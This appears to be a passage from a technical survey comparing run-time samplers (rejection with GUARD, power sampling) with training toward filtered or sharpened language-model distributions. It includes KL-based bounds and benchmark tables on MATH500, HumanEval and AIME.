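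Hidden reasoning gives a trained model a similar freedom. Lin and colleagues show that autoregressive models become much more expressive if they can first write text that the reader doesn't see. For example, a model could choose an assignment in the hidden text and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. But the probability of the visible text is then hard to compute, because it is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. DPG and trajectory balance both need the policy's probability for each sample, so developers who use them usually define the target over the reasoning and the answer together.

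### Training first, then rejecting failures

A developer can train an approximate sampler and still check its outputs. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a policy to approximate the filtered model, then samples from the policy and returns the first output that passes the check. The training reduces the number of samples needed.

How well this works depends on the forward KL. Let p* be the filtered model, μ the policy's pass rate and π₊ the distribution of the policy's passing outputs, which is what GUARD returns. On passing outputs, π(y) = μ · π₊(y). Substituting this into the forward KL gives the paper's central theorem:

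KL(p*‖π) = KL(p*‖π₊) + log(1/μ).

DPG minimizes the left side, the forward KL. The first term on the right measures how far the returned outputs are from the filtered model, and the second measures how many draws it takes to produce them. Neither term can be negative, so lowering the forward KL puts a tighter limit on both.

In the toy example, the balanced policy passes 93% of the time, and its forward KL of 0.07 comes entirely from failures. Rejecting those failures takes an average of 1.08 draws per output and gives exactly the filtered model. The lopsided policy passes 98% of the time, but 0.89 of its forward KL of 0.91 comes from the wrong mix of correct outputs, which rejection can't fix.

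The theorem also makes the earlier DPG results look better. On the 2022 tasks with GPT-2 small, outputs from DPG with a baseline passed the check only 49% to 77% of the time. But a developer who can run the check on each output needs only 1.3 to 2 draws on average to get one that passes.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD by having Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, generate texts of 30 tokens that had to contain "amazing". The original model did this once in 435 draws. They compared three ways of getting a better sampler: prompting the model to include the word, supervised training on passing samples from the original model, and DPG. DPG worked best when its first training examples came from the prompted model, which avoided the early stage when almost no samples pass.

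Training with 800,000 samples, GUARD raised the pass rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of draws per passing output from 435 to 2.4. After about 1,850 outputs, the draws saved equal the number used in training. Supervised training was less effective with the same number of samples. Only about 1,840 of 800,000 samples from the original model would pass, and the policy stopped improving after a while.

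Prompting alone gave a high pass rate without training, but its passing texts were further from the filtered model. They tended to use "amazing" near the beginning and were more like one another. The average similarity between two texts was 0.49 with prompting, compared with 0.37 for both DPG and the filtered model.

They also tried a sampler that writes normally but forces the word in as the last token if it hasn't already appeared. The forward KL from the filtered model to this sampler was 6.06, compared with 0.63 for GUARD's outputs. The original model's value is log 435 ≈ 6.08, so forcing the word brought the distribution almost no closer to the target. In most texts from the filtered model, the word appears before the last token, and the forced sampler gives those texts the same probabilities as the original model does.

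In a second task, GPT-2 continued a sad story opening, and the last sentence had to be strongly positive. Training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. DPG overtook supervised training at 1.5 million samples. If training took that many, it would break even after about 7,600 passing stories. The experiment used only five openings, so it doesn't show whether training would also save samples on new ones.

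GUARD's guarantee is only as reliable as its check, which must be available whenever someone uses the model. A proof assistant or a word filter meets this condition, but the answer key for a set of mathematics problems doesn't, because it covers the training problems and not the questions that users will ask. A developer can therefore use the key only in training.

### Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

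The sharpened distribution, proportional to a(y)^α, needs no check. One can either sample from it approximately at run time or train toward it, and so compare the two approaches directly.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* uses a run-time method called power sampling. The sampler generates an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries to revise it ten times after each block. Each time, it picks a random earlier position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' scores. The normalizing constant cancels in this ratio. With enough attempts, the samples would follow the sharpened distribution exactly.

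They used α = 4 and compared the sampler with GRPO training on the MATH dataset. The table shows single-answer accuracy on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Model and test | Untrained | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
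| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

GRPO training used mathematics problems, and on mathematics it beat power sampling by 3 to 4 points with both Qwen models. Power sampling did better on programming, which the training did not cover. The Phi results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Power sampling also kept more variety, and with several attempts per problem on MATH500, it solved more problems than GRPO.

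Power sampling raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 25 points, but lowering the temperature alone gives 19 of those points without extra compute.

Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for answers that averaged 679 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that using it on a set of questions takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight answers per question. A training pass over the 7,500 MATH training problems with 16 answers each generates 120,000 answers. Ignoring gradient updates, using ordinary sampling on the trained model instead of power sampling would save that much generation after about 15,300 questions.

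Training compares better with sampling at run time as answers get longer. The expected number of tokens for the run-time method grows with the square of the answer's length, so its multiplier over ordinary sampling grows in proportion to length. With the same settings, an 8,000-token answer would take about 104 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Faster samplers strengthen the case for sampling at run time. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate answers in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. It reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler. This reduces waiting time more than computation, since 16 candidates still take about 16 times as many tokens as one answer. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by revising an answer only near points where the model was uncertain about the next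 token.

GRPO and power sampling have different targets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of amortization. Measuring that effect requires a model trained toward the same distribution that the sampler draws from.

### Training on the sampler's distribution

Tomihari and Sato did this in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on 500 MATH training problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answers. The results on MATH500 were:

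| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned on power samples | 64.3% | 72.2% | not reported |

With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned model recovered about two thirds of the sampler's gain. At a lower temperature, it matched the sampler with one generation per answer. If the sampler ran once per training problem at 8.84 times the usual compute, the fine-tuned model would need to answer about 560 questions to save as much compute as the sampler used, not counting fine-tuning.

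The same paper gives a bound on the harm from imperfect training. If accuracy is the measure, the trained model falls short of the exact sharpened distribution by at most

√( KL(p‖π)/2 ),

where p is the sharpened distribution and the KL is an average over prompts. A divergence of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. An average of only 0.001 per token gives 0.6 over 600 tokens, and the bound then allows a loss of 55 points. The real loss may be much smaller, but for long answers only tests can show it.

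Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, train on the model's own answers instead of a stored set. For each question, the current policy writes 16 candidates in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. As in *Power-SMC*, the method drops or copies candidates during generation. It then raises the log-probability of each finished answer in proportion to its importance weight. With one choice of divergence, this is DPG with self-normalized weights and the sharpened distribution as its target. In their experiments, they used a nearby Rényi divergence.

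They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps, with two questions per step, and tested it on 250 MATH500 problems at temperature 0.25:

| Model | One answer | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Trained | 78.4% | 80.0% |

One answer from the trained model was almost as accurate as the original model with 16 candidates. Training required generating 9,600 answers, and the trained model generates 15 fewer answers per question, so it makes up for the training after 640 questions, or about 3,200 if scoring and updates are counted at the earlier rates. All the training questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so the benefit carried over to harder questions whose targets the model had not trained on. Training on mathematics alone also raised the accuracy of four models on HumanEval by 3.5 to 5.3 points, although the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this version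 could be chance.

Other models gained less. Training raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 65.5% to 78.3% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling, but lowering the temperature without training gave 78.5%. With Qwen3-14B-Base at the lower temperature, training raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%, a gain only slightly larger than the standard error of 2.9 points. The clearest exception is a DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning. A lower temperature didn't help it on MATH500, while training added 4.4 points.

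A trained model can also be accurate without reproducing the target distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this by estimating the exponent that best describes how training changed the next-token probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The target exponent was 4, but the highest estimate was 2.02, and the estimate fell to 1.21 on answers written by the original model. Training had moved the model only part of the way to the target, and mostly on the kind of text that the trained model writes. Sampling at temperature 0.25 then sharpens the model's distribution a second time, token by token. In both studies, the trained model therefore replaces the run-time sampler for producing correct answers, but probably not for drawing samples from the sharpened distribution. Run-time samplers also miss that distribution, by more than the model that Talwar, Nemeth and Moss fine-tuned.

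On harder problems, sampling at run time may not improve accuracy enough to be worth amortizing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. On the 2025 problems, its accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, its accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 11.1% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often give repetitive text a high probability, so the sharpened distribution itself may favour it. A policy trained to match that distribution would then learn to produce repetitive text.
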